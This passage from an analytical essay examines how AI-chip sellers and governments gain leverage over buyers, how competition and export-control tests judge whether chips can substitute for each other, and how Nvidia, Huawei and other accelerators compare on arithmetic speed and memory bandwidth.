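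**The cost to the seller.** The buyer will set x higher if carrying out the threat would cost the seller little. Market power can raise that cost. A seller with a Lerner index of 0.6 loses 60 cents of profit on every dollar of sales it gives up, so its buyers have some reason to suspect a bluff. Clayton and colleagues point out that a country that stops selling to one buyer has to find another, which may push down the price of its goods. A seller may carry out a costly threat anyway to protect its reputation, because if it lets one buyer off, others will expect the same.

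When a government bans a sale, the company's shareholders bear much of the loss. This can make the government's threat more believable than the company's own, although the company can lobby against the ban. Threatening a very large economy is expensive even for a government. In *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, a comment on the paper of the same name, Mayer (2025) simulated US barriers to imports from Vietnam and from China. Vietnam lost up to 3% of its welfare from the barriers against it, while the United States lost almost nothing. The barriers against China reduced US welfare by up to 2%, even though China did not retaliate in the simulation. An export ban on chips would work differently, but it too could hurt the United States more when the buyer is large.

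During a shortage, carrying out the threat costs the seller much less, because it can sell the withheld chips to the next customer in the queue. The shortage also increases H, because rival suppliers have already promised their chips to other customers.

These two effects can partly offset each other. The customer that gets the withheld chips may cancel its order with a rival supplier, freeing chips that the cut-off buyer could buy. When the queue is long, this doesn't help the buyer much, because it has to compete for those chips with everyone else still waiting.

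A shortage can make the seller's promise of continued supply less believable. Once the buyer has complied, a seller with a long queue has little commercial reason to keep serving it. A government may also come under pressure to save scarce chips for companies at home. If the buyer expects this, y is high and the threat is weaker.

A long-term contract can help lower y. A hegemon can also commit to limiting its future demands, for instance by accepting the rules of an international organisation. Clayton and colleagues find that this can increase the hegemon's power, because other countries then have less reason to protect themselves by avoiding its products.

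The best demands burden the buyer little and benefit the seller a lot. Clayton and colleagues discuss the US campaign to make European companies stop using telecommunications equipment from Huawei. Each company considered only what it would lose by complying. But this equipment is more useful when more companies use it, so every company that dropped it also made it less attractive to others, including some that Washington could not pressure directly. The United States therefore gained more from the campaign than one would expect from looking at any single company's decision.

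Asking for too much can backfire, especially when a seller makes the same demand of many buyers. Mayer compares this to the Laffer curve, the idea that raising tax rates can eventually reduce tax revenue. As the demand grows, the buyers that comply give more but others start to refuse, so in Mayer's example average compliance first rises and then falls. The seller could make a different demand of each buyer, but it would have to know how much each would accept.

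These conditions were all present in the Suez crisis of 1956. The United States wanted Britain to withdraw its troops from the canal, and threatened to withhold support for Britain's currency reserves while the pound was under attack. Britain withdrew. It had a lot to lose, it knew exactly what Washington wanted, and it could avoid a currency crisis by complying.

### Leverage and denial

Governments also practice denial, which means withholding goods to weaken the buyer without asking for anything in return. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of nuclear, military and industrial goods to the Soviet Union through a committee called CoCom. Clayton and colleagues describe this as economic containment. They also discuss the Biden administration's framework for AI exports, which sorted countries into three tiers by how close they were to US interests. The administration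 aimed to use access to American AI technology as leverage to obtain concessions.

A permanent ban leaves nothing to bargain with. The buyer loses its supply whether it refuses or complies, so x and y are both 1, and the inequality becomes C < 0. This is false for any demand that burdens the buyer, however large H is. The ban may harm the buyer enormously, but the buyer has no reason to concede if the harm will continue anyway.

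A government can turn a ban into leverage by offering to lift it on stated terms. The buyer then stands to gain by complying, if it believes the offer and has not found an adequate replacement. A government can also ban sales of its best chips, keep selling weaker ones, and then threaten to stop those sales too. The leverage from that threat is limited to what the buyer would lose if the sales stopped. Even a permanent ban can help a government bargain with other buyers, because it makes threats against them more believable.

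Denying a rival chips conflicts with using the same chips as leverage, because leverage works best when the buyer complies and keeps receiving them. A government that trades chips for a concession also gives its rival computing power, so it has to decide whether the concession is worth more than the weakness that denial could have caused.

A buyer may lose its supply because the seller's threat failed, rather than because the seller set out to deny it chips. Mayer suggests that governments sometimes carry out threats because neither side fully knows how much the conflict would hurt the other. Successful leverage is much harder to see in trade statistics, because a buyer that complies with a threat keeps receiving chips as before.

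### When a state sells chips to its rival

The United States and China trade with each other, but they also compete for influence over other countries. American chips can help Chinese companies build AI services that those countries might use instead of American ones. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model this problem with two hegemons that sell inputs to each other.

Each hegemon first decides how heavily to tax or subsidise exports of inputs, such as chips, to its rival. Each then makes demands on third countries and threatens to withdraw the products its industries make from those inputs. Production and trade follow. A third country that refuses one hegemon can still buy from the other, so each hegemon's product limits the other's leverage.

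Suppose, for illustration, that a third country values American AI at 100 and Chinese AI at 90. Having both is worth only 110 if they are close substitutes, but 190 if they do unrelated jobs. Restricting American chip sales makes Chinese AI worse and lowers its value to 60.

| Relationship between the products | US chip policy | American AI alone | Chinese AI alone | Both | Most the US can demand | Left for the third country |
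|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes | Sell | 100 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 80 |
| Close substitutes | Restrict | 100 | 60 | 105 | 45 | 55 |
| Unrelated | Sell | 100 | 90 | 190 | 100 | 0 |
| Unrelated | Restrict | 100 | 60 | 160 | 100 | 0 |

The United States can demand at most the value of both products minus the value of Chinese AI alone. China can make a similar demand, and the last column shows what the third country keeps after meeting both demands.

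When the products are close substitutes, restricting chips raises the US limit from 20 to 45. The United States should therefore restrict sales if it loses less than 25 in chip profits. Clayton and colleagues call this containment. When the products are unrelated, the restriction sacrifices chip sales without adding to US leverage over the third country, so the United States does better to trade with its rival for profit, which they call accommodation.

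A hegemon that accommodates its rival may still tax chip exports. In the paper's numerical example, it does so when the two products are nearly unrelated, because it has market power and can earn more by raising the price. A tax on chip exports is therefore weak evidence that a government is trying to contain its rival.

Third countries can benefit from the rivalry. In the example, a country that can choose between two similar AI services keeps 80 out of 110, while a country that needs both keeps nothing. But the country with a choice does worse when the United States restricts chips, because the restriction weakens its best alternative to American AI.

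The model explains only one of the motives governments can have for chip controls. It leaves out military uses of AI, so it can't show whether a government should deny chips to a rival's armed forces. Its conclusion also depends on how closely American and Chinese AI services can replace each other in third countries, which may vary by use. A country might switch its customer-service chatbots to a Chinese model but not the systems that run its banks.

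Clayton and colleagues also sketch what happens if the two hegemons bargain directly. Each does best by threatening actions that would hurt the other more than itself. Clayton and colleagues see this pattern in US threats over semiconductors and Chinese threats over rare-earth metals. In the sketch, the threats affect how the two powers divide the gains from a deal, and both drop their threats once they reach one.

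## What makes a substitute close

A buyer that can easily replace a supplier's chips has little to fear if that supplier cuts it off. Competition authorities and export-control officials both have formal tests for whether one product can replace another. Together, these tests cover most of what a threatened buyer would need to know, although neither was designed to measure leverage.

### Cross-price elasticity

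Economists often measure how closely two products compete by the cross-price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales of one product when the price of another rises by 1%:

E = % change in sales of B ÷ % change in price of A

If a 10% rise in the price of Nvidia's GPUs increases sales of TPUs by 20%, E is 2. E is positive for substitutes and negative for products that people use together, such as GPUs and the networking equipment that connects them.

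A small rival can look like a closer substitute than it is. Suppose Nvidia raises its price by 5% and loses orders for 1,000 chips to a competitor. If the competitor was selling 20,000 chips, its sales rise by 5% and the cross-price elasticity (E) is 1. If the competitor was selling only 1,000, its sales double and E is 20, although Nvidia has lost the same number of orders.

In a shortage, cross-price elasticity (E) can understate how close a substitute is. A rival that has sold out can't sell more, whatever Nvidia charges, so E is zero even if every Nvidia customer would switch. E also describes the effect of small price changes, while a buyer facing a cut-off has to replace its entire supply.

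### The hypothetical monopolist test

Competition authorities must decide which products belong to the same market before calculating market shares. The US Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the merger guidelines, describes a common method called the hypothetical monopolist test. Officials imagine that one company is the only seller of a group of products, then ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small but significant amount, usually 5%, and keep it there. If so, the group is a market. If the increase would be unprofitable because too many buyers would switch to something else, the group is too narrow and officials have to widen it.

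How many is too many depends on the profit margin. Let t be the price rise and m the margin before it, both as shares of the original price. Each remaining sale now earns t + m instead of m, so the company breaks even if the share of sales it loses is

critical loss = t / (t + m)

With a margin of 75%, close to Nvidia's gross margin, and a 5% price rise, the critical loss is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%.

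Top-end AI accelerators, including those of Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, almost certainly pass the test as a group. If one company sold them all and raised the price by 5%, its customers could turn to older chips, ordinary processors or gaming GPUs, or they could do less computing. The price rise would be unprofitable only if they cut their purchases by more than 6.25%. A cut that large is very unlikely in late 2026. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and AI companies still wanted more chips than they could get. Demand was growing at the same time, so this doesn't isolate the effect of price. But chips are only part of the cost of computing, so a 5% rise in their price makes computing less than 5% more expensive.

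It is harder to say whether GPUs are a market by themselves. When the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox (*Case M.9424*, 2019), Nvidia argued that its GPUs competed with every kind of data-centre processor, including Google's TPUs. The Commission questioned customers and competitors, and disagreed. All the customers that answered had bought Nvidia's GPUs for their GPU-accelerated data centres between 2017 and 2019, and the only alternative any of them had considered was AMD's GPUs. A large majority also said they would not rent a cloud company's own accelerators, such as TPUs, even if GPU servers became more expensive.

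Some of this evidence is out of date. At the time, Google did not sell TPUs to other companies, and some of the customers were universities whose funding rules made renting difficult. But the Commission used the same market definition again in December 2024, when it approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai. It found that Nvidia "likely holds a dominant position" in data-centre GPUs, according to EU Reporter's *Commission approves acquisition of Run:ai by NVIDIA*.

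Nvidia's apparent power depends heavily on how broadly officials define the market. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, cites estimates that Nvidia has more than 90% of the data-centre GPU market in 2026. Epoch AI, which also counts TPUs and other accelerators, puts Nvidia's share at 66%.

A seller can also keep its customers away from alternatives. For example, the European Commission found that Nvidia's licence terms banned the use of its gaming GPUs in data centres. The US Justice Department is still investigating whether Nvidia structured a licensing deal with Groq, a rival chip designer whose founder it hired, to avoid antitrust review (Stanciuc 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). It is also reviewing Nvidia's $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while a years-long investigation of Nvidia's broader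 practices continues (Hess 2026, *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition*). One worry is that Nvidia could tie the platform's developers to its own chips (Bologa 2026, *AI Antitrust*), though Nvidia has promised to keep supporting other companies' hardware.

During a shortage, the hypothetical monopolist test can define markets too narrowly. If every chip company has a queue of customers, any of them could raise its price by 5% and still sell everything it makes. AMD's accelerators would then count as a market of their own, even if AMD's customers would be just as happy with Nvidia's. The US Department of Justice lets officials use expected future conditions instead of current ones, but this helps only if they can predict when the shortage will end.

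### The cellophane fallacy

The test can also draw a market too broadly if the seller is already charging a monopoly price. This error is called the cellophane fallacy, after the US Supreme Court case *United States v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co* (1956). Du Pont made almost 75% of the cellophane sold in the United States, and the government accused it of monopolisation. The Court decided that cellophane competed with waxed paper, foil and other flexible wrapping materials. Du Pont's share of that larger market was only 17.9%, and it won the case. One of the Court's reasons was that customers were very sensitive to changes in price or quality, even though cellophane cost two or three times as much as its chief competitors.

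A monopolist raises its price until a further increase would lose it too many customers. At that price, its customers are bound to be sensitive to further increases, and products they would never have considered at a lower price start to look like alternatives.

Suppose a company is the only seller of a chip that costs $20,000 to make. It could sell 80 chips at $20,000, and it loses one sale for every $1,000 it adds to the price. Its profit is highest at a price of $60,000, when it sells 40 chips and makes $1.6 million. Raising the price by 5%, to $63,000, would reduce its sales to 37 and its profit to $1.591 million. The chip therefore does not qualify as a market under the test at the current price, even though its only seller charges three times what it costs to make. It would qualify if the test started from a price of $20,000, because a 5% rise would then increase profit from zero to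 $79,000.

*Market Power and Market Definition in Monopolization Cases* notes that even economists often talk about a monopolist's ability to "raise" its price, although it has usually already done so. The US Department of Justice allows officials to start from the likely price in a more competitive market. For AI chips, nobody knows that price, especially since scarcity would keep it above cost. Officials could instead ask whether Nvidia's price would fall noticeably if buyers had more alternatives.

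OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is only weak evidence that Nvidia lacks market power, since Nvidia's high prices may be why OpenAI is considering them.

For leverage, however, the current price is the right one for judging substitutes, because the seller is threatening to withhold chips that the buyer can now get at that price. A monopolist has hardly any leverage over customers who are about to leave, but it may have plenty over the rest. In du Pont's time, cellophane covered at least 75% of American cigarette packs but less than 7% of bakery products, so a tobacco company probably had more to fear from a cut-off than a baker did.

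### Foreign availability

Export officials have to judge whether refusing to sell an item will have any effect if the buyer can get it elsewhere. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers most export controls, has a formal test for this in part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. Foreign availability exists when an item is "comparable in quality" to the controlled one, is "available-in-fact to a country, from a non-U.S. source", and is available in large enough quantities to make the control, or the denial of a licence, "ineffective".

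An item that the country makes for itself counts as available, so Huawei's chips would count for China. To judge quality, officials compare the two items' function, technological approach, performance, maintainability and service life, along with anything else relevant to the purpose of the control. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that all the criteria are met, the government must lift the control or grant the licence, unless it has foreign policy reasons to refuse or the president overrides the finding on national security grounds. After an override, the government must negotiate with the countries that supply the alternative to try to get them to stop.

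For a country such as China, the regulation defines a sufficient quantity as one that meets the country's military needs. China's armed forces might have all the chips they need while its AI companies have far too few. The control would then be ineffective under part 768, even though those companies would still give up a lot to get American chips. A test of leverage therefore has to use the quantity the buyer itself wants.

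BIS appears never to have applied part 768 to AI chips. It must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, whenever it starts an assessment, and no such notice is known for AI chips. The procedure seems to be rare. BIS expected only two respondents, each needing 255 hours, according to its undated paperwork notice, *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*. Congress repealed most of the law behind the procedure in 2018, according to a legal note on the trade-law website CustomsMobile, but the regulation remained in place in June 2026.

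The Trump administration seems to have made a similar judgement informally. Before it allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, White House officials reportedly reviewed the performance of Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Ascend chips (Tom's Hardware, *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports*). President Trump announced the decision in December 2025. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny licences for such chips and began to review applications case by case (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*). The new policy covers chips below set limits on arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which are roughly at the H200's level (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). These limits depend on the American chip's performance, so a chip can qualify whether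 or not Huawei makes anything comparable.

### A five-part test

The hypothetical monopolist test is about price and what customers want, and it leaves the capacity of other suppliers to a later stage of the analysis. The foreign availability test covers quality and quantity, but price is not one of its criteria. Neither includes a delivery date. A buyer that wants to know how well it could withstand a cut-off needs all of these things:

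| Part of the test | What the buyer needs to find out |
|---|---|
| Cost per unit of useful work | How much more the same computing would cost, including electricity |
| Quantity | How much of the lost computing the rival could supply |
| Time to delivery | How long it would take to get the new chips running |
| Switching cost | What it would cost, once, to move software and staff to the new chips |
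| Independence from the same chokepoint | Whether whoever cut off the old chips could also cut off the new ones |

A substitute can do well on four of these and still be useless. A cheap and plentiful chip doesn't help a buyer facing a threat from the United States if Washington can block that chip too. Part 768 partly covers this, since applicants should report how much the foreign item relies on American technology and which American components it contains. Time can be just as decisive. Fabrication starts about 16 weeks before a chip ships, so even a rival with spare capacity needs about four months to deliver unless it has chips in stock.

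### A worked comparison

Suppose a company can no longer buy chip A, which costs $30,000 and draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling. A rival offers chip B for $15,000. B runs the company's work a third as fast as A and draws 1.2 kilowatts. Both chips run around the clock for four years, or 35,040 hours. These numbers are hypothetical.

B is cheaper to buy, but the company needs three of them to replace one A. This assumes that three chips can share the work without slowing each other down, which is generous to B. The three cost $45,000 and draw 3.6 kilowatts. If p is the price of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the same work costs:

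with A: $30,000 + 35,040 × 1.0 × p

with B: $45,000 + 35,040 × 3.6 × p

Suppose also that this work is worth $60,000 to the company. Its gain is $60,000 minus the cost of the chips and electricity.

| Electricity price per kWh | Cost with A | Cost with B | Gain with A | Gain with B | Share of the gain that B preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.03 | $31,051 | $48,784 | $28,949 | $11,216 | 39% |
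| $0.10 | $33,504 | $57,614 | $26,496 | $2,386 | 9% |
| $0.20 | $37,008 | $70,229 | $22,992 | none | 0% |

The price of electricity determines whether B is worth using at all. At 3 cents, B preserves 39% of the gain, but above about 12 cents, the company would do better not to do the work. Even free electricity wouldn't make B as good as A, because B would still cost 50% more.

The price of electricity matters much less if the work is very valuable. If the work is worth $200,000 instead of $60,000, B preserves about 90% of the gain with electricity at 3 cents and 86% at 10 cents. A leading AI developer might therefore tolerate a very inefficient chip, while a company whose AI service barely makes money could not.

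Electricity also has to be available where the chips are. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a region can lack the power lines and substations for new data centres even when the country has enough electricity. A site with a 36-megawatt connection can run 36,000 of chip A but only 30,000 of chip B, which do the work of 10,000 A's. Switching from A to B would therefore cut the site's computing power by 72%, however cheap its electricity is.

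The other parts of the test can make B a much worse substitute. Suppose the company wanted 10,000 of chip A, has enough grid capacity for either chip, and pays 3 cents for electricity. It would have gained $289 million with A, and it could gain $112 million with 30,000 of chip B, or $92 million if moving its software to B costs $20 million. If B's maker can deliver only 12,000 chips, enough to replace 4,000 A's, the company gains $45 million, or $25 million after the switching cost. That is only 9% of the gain from A, and a long wait would reduce it further. If electricity were 10 cents, the gain from the 12,000 chips would be less than the switching cost, so the company would not switch.

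So the cut-off does about $265 million of harm at 3 cents, and the seller of A cannot demand more than that. If a government that cut off A could also cut off B, the harm would rise to the full $289 million.

### How closeness depends on the buyer and the use

An American AI laboratory that Nvidia refused to supply could buy or rent Google's TPUs. A Chinese laboratory mostly could not, because the TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the arithmetic speed of the H200, which puts it above the limit for case-by-case review. Even for the American laboratory, TPUs give little protection against a problem at TSMC, which makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips.

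Under competition law, the US Department of Justice can define a market as narrow as a single customer if a seller can set different terms for different customers and those customers can't get around them by buying through someone else. Export controls make it illegal to resell restricted chips to China, so Chinese and American buyers can be in separate markets for the same chip.

Huawei's Ascend chips are a more distant substitute for buyers who have more to lose by ignoring US export rules. In May 2025, BIS issued guidance that nobody, American or foreign, may use, sell or finance several Ascend models, according to Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025). BIS's stated reason was that Huawei had probably developed or produced them in violation of those rules. Covington's *Unpacking the BIS Guidance on Chinese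 AI Chip Use* (2025) adds that BIS also wanted to deter companies from using Chinese chips in place of American designs. A Chinese company with no prospect of buying Nvidia's best chips has little to lose by ignoring the guidance, but a Malaysian cloud company that depends on American suppliers has much more to lose.

How close a substitute is depends as much on the use as on the buyer. Cloud companies told the European Commission in 2019 that GPUs were cheaper overall for some applications and TPUs or other accelerators for others. The political scientist Mertens argues in *Geoeconomic Power and Vulnerability* that chokepoints arise product by product, so buyers may be unable to replace one of a company's products but able to replace the rest easily.

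Nvidia's H20 is a good substitute for inference but a poor one for training. A company would need almost seven H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. That is a serious handicap in training, but inference depends more on memory bandwidth, and *The H20 Problem*, by the Washington think tank IFP, describes the H20 as optimised for inference. IFP also says that China's Tencent installed H20s at a site for training a large model, probably in violation of US export controls. A buyer with nothing better may still train on inference chips and accept the extra cost.

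## How rival chips compare in speed and memory bandwidth

The H20 is good at inference and poor at training because the two jobs strain different parts of a chip. At every step, an accelerator calculates and also fetches the numbers for the calculation from memory. It can do both at once, so whichever takes longer sets the pace. Engineers call this the roofline model:

time for a step = the longer of (operations ÷ peak speed) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

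The roofline model is named after the roof-like shape of a graph that plots a chip's speed against the number of operations it does with each byte it reads from memory. The line slopes upwards while memory bandwidth limits the chip, then goes flat once the chip reaches its peak arithmetic speed.

Makers quote peak speed in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second, and memory bandwidth in terabytes per second (TB/s).

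### Reading a prompt and writing an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Take a model with 70 billion weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and let each weight occupy one byte. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 GB of weights and do about two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.98 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s, so the two times are:

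arithmetic: 140 billion operations ÷ 1.98 PFLOPS = 0.07 milliseconds

memory: 70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s = 21 milliseconds

Generating the token takes 21 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of that time. A chip with 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth would take about 44 milliseconds, even if its arithmetic were ten times faster.

When reading the user's prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together because the whole text is there from the start. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it still reads the weights only once but does 1,000 times as much arithmetic as for a single token. The arithmetic takes an H100 about 71 milliseconds, longer than reading the weights, so arithmetic is now the limit. Arithmetic usually limits training too, since each step runs the model on many thousands of tokens at once. Engineers call reading the prompt "prefill" and writing the answer "decode".

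These are best-case times. Real chips rarely reach their peak speed, and how close they get depends heavily on their software.

### Serving many users at once

Companies usually run a chip for many people at once. If 100 people are waiting for their next token, the chip can read each weight from memory once and use it for all of them.

| Users served at once | Arithmetic (ms) | Reading the weights (ms) | Tokens per second, all users |
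|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 21 | 48 |
| 100 | 7 | 21 | 4,800 |
| 295 | 21 | 21 | 14,100 |
| 600 | 42 | 21 | 14,100 |

Up to about 295 simultaneous users, each extra user adds almost no delay. Beyond that, arithmetic becomes the limit and everyone waits longer. The threshold is the chip's peak arithmetic speed divided by twice its memory bandwidth, so a chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory reaches it with far fewer users.

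The table leaves out the key-value cache, which users cannot share. The chip stores intermediate results in this cache to avoid reprocessing the whole conversation for every token, and it has to read the cache as well as the weights. If each conversation's cache takes up half a gigabyte, an H100 with 80 GB of memory has room for only 20 conversations after loading the weights. It then produces about 840 tokens a second, far fewer than 14,100.

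An H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100, but it has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth. It could serve 142 of these conversations at once and produce about 4,800 tokens a second, nearly six times as many as an H100. The difference shrinks when several chips share one copy of the model. If passing data between chips took no time, eight H100s working together would produce about 6,000 tokens a second per chip, and eight H200s about 9,000.

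An H100 takes about twice as long to read one user's cache of this size as to do that user's arithmetic, so memory bandwidth remains the limit however many people use the chip. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), an engineer's guide to Nvidia's newest system, lists decoding with large caches among the jobs that gain most from extra bandwidth.

### What the makers' specifications show

Some companies now make separate chips for different kinds of work. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, does arithmetic about 25% faster than the TPU 8i, its chip for serving users, but the 8i has about 32% more memory bandwidth (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). Huawei puts the same logic die in two products with different memory. When presenting the company's plans, Huawei's Eric Xu said the Ascend 950PR is for prefill and the 950DT is for decode and training (2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD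 Interconnect*).

Epoch AI thinks scarcity also shaped Huawei's choice of memory for the 950PR. High-bandwidth memory is hard for Huawei to get, so the chip probably uses a slower, more plentiful kind. The slower memory does little to slow prefill, which is limited by arithmetic speed.

The table also draws on Nvidia's and AMD's product pages and on AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025). Dates are of release or announcement. Dashes mark figures missing from the makers' documents.

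| Chip | Date | 8-bit speed (PFLOPS) | 4-bit speed (PFLOPS) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.98 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 | 0.30 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2024 | 1.98 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | about 1.4 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 | 35 | 288 | 19.2 | about 1.8 |
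| AMD MI455X | July 2026 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 432 | 23.3 | – |
| Google TPU 8t | April 2026 | – | 12.6 | 216 | 6.5 | – |
| Google TPU 8i | April 2026 | – | 10.1 | 288 | 8.6 | – |
| Amazon Trainium3 | December 2025 | 2.5 | – | 144 | 4.9 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | – |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 | – |

Even official figures can mislead. Nvidia advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in 4-bit inference, but that "sparse" figure assumes the chip can skip some multiplications because they involve zeros. Without that assumption, the figure is 35. The chip-industry site xpu.pub compares the 40 PFLOPS of AMD's MI455X with Nvidia's 50, which makes the AMD chip look about 20% slower. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* uses the 35, which is the fairer comparison and makes the AMD chip 15% faster.

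Specifications also change. Nvidia gave Rubin's bandwidth as 22 TB/s in January, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, but Nvidia's product page now lists 19.2 TB/s. That revision raised AMD's lead in bandwidth from 6% to 21% without a change to AMD's chip.

Power use is harder to compare. *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin at about 1.8 kilowatts, 0.4 kilowatts more than its predecessor, the B300. If that is right, Rubin does 3.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B300 for about 30% more power. AMD's previous chip, the MI355X, draws up to 1.4 kilowatts, according to TweakTown's *AMD's new Instinct MI355X AI GPU has up to 288GB HBM3E memory*.

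Chips from Cambricon and Alibaba, two of Huawei's Chinese competitors, are even harder to compare with Nvidia's. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire puts Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, which would be about a quarter of an H100's. Cambricon also has a newer chip, the Siyuan 690. Alibaba says its Zhenwu M890, launched in 2026, is three times as fast as the chip it replaced, but that is little help in comparing it with an Nvidia chip.

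### Two estimates of the Chinese gap

In a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire argues against the December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales to China. McGuire calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027.

A May 2026 Morgan Stanley report seems to suggest otherwise. It found that Huawei's Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 produced 50–150% more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*.

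Both can be right, mainly because they compare Chinese chips with different American ones. McGuire used Nvidia's best, while Morgan Stanley used a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy export rules. At 8-bit arithmetic, an Ascend 950 is about 3.4 times as fast as an H20, half as fast as an H100, and less than 6% as fast as a Rubin.

The two estimates also measure different things. McGuire compared arithmetic speed, while tokens per second can depend on either arithmetic or memory. The table shows best-case times for the 70-billion-weight model, leaving out the caches.

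| Chip | Reading a 1,000-token prompt (ms) | One token for one user (ms) | One token for each of 200 users (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 473 | 18 | 95 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 140 | 44 | 44 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 140 | 18 | 28 |
| Nvidia H100 | 71 | 21 | 21 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 8 | 4 | 4 |

With a single user, the H20 generates text more than twice as fast as the 950PR, because its memory is 2.5 times as fast. Beyond 37 users, the H20's slow arithmetic limits its speed, and beyond about 92 users the 950PR is faster. The 950PR's advantage is 50–150% with roughly 140–230 users at once. The Next Web does not say which model or how many users Morgan Stanley assumed, so this comparison shows only that the bank's result is plausible. Large caches would favour the H20, because they require more reading from memory.

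The same table shows that a seventeenfold gap is close to the worst case for Huawei. A Rubin processes a prompt 17.5 times as fast as a 950DT, but it generates text for a single user only about five times as fast.

The gap in value for money may be even smaller. Epoch AI assumes prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for a 950DT. At those prices, a dollar spent on the B300 buys 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed as a dollar spent on the 950DT, but the same bandwidth. However, the 950DT price is a guess, and the calculation leaves out electricity and the cost of the extra networking.

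Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* places the 950PR between the H100 and the H200, although by Huawei's figures it has half the 8-bit speed and less than half the bandwidth of an H100. The placement makes some sense only if the 950PR works with 4-bit numbers, since its 2 PFLOPS then roughly match the H100's 8-bit speed. Tom's Hardware also repeats an estimate that the 950PR is 2.8 times as fast as the H20, but adds that nobody can verify it because the H20 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic.

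### How the gap is changing

McGuire found that Huawei's next chip, the 950, would be weaker than its current one, the Ascend 910C, in total processing performance (TPP). US export rules use this measure, which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The 910C does about 0.78 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, for a score of about 12.5, while the 950 does 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers, for a score of 8.

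McGuire suggests that Huawei may be struggling to make advanced chips at home. This fits Epoch AI's account, in which Huawei shrank each of the 950's two logic dies from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably because a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. But the 950's lower score exaggerates what buyers lose. The 910C has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the 950 is faster for 8-bit work.

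The seventeenfold gap has arrived early, since Rubin is already on sale and its 8-bit speed is 17.5 times that of the Ascend 950. Huawei has also moved up the release of its next generation, the Ascend 960. McGuire relied on a 2025 roadmap that scheduled it for the last quarter of 2027. In September 2026, Huawei said that the 960DT would come out in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

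If the 960DT reaches the planned 2 PFLOPS, Rubin will be about nine times as fast in 8-bit work. Rubin will have only twice the memory bandwidth, since ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) lists the 960DT at 9.6 TB/s. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is double what observers had expected. If they had expected the 4 PFLOPS in the 2025 roadmap, the 960PR would reach 8 PFLOPS, and Rubin would be only about four times as fast in 4-bit work.

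Nvidia is also preparing its next chip, Rubin Ultra. Epoch AI expects it to have between one and two times Rubin's 4-bit speed, though the denser racks planned for it have reportedly been delayed to 2028. The gap may narrow when the 960DT comes out and widen again when Rubin Ultra does. These forecasts also depend on Huawei keeping to its schedule, which it has done fairly well so far. The first computing cluster to use the 950DT began operating in November 2026, in the quarter Huawei had promised.

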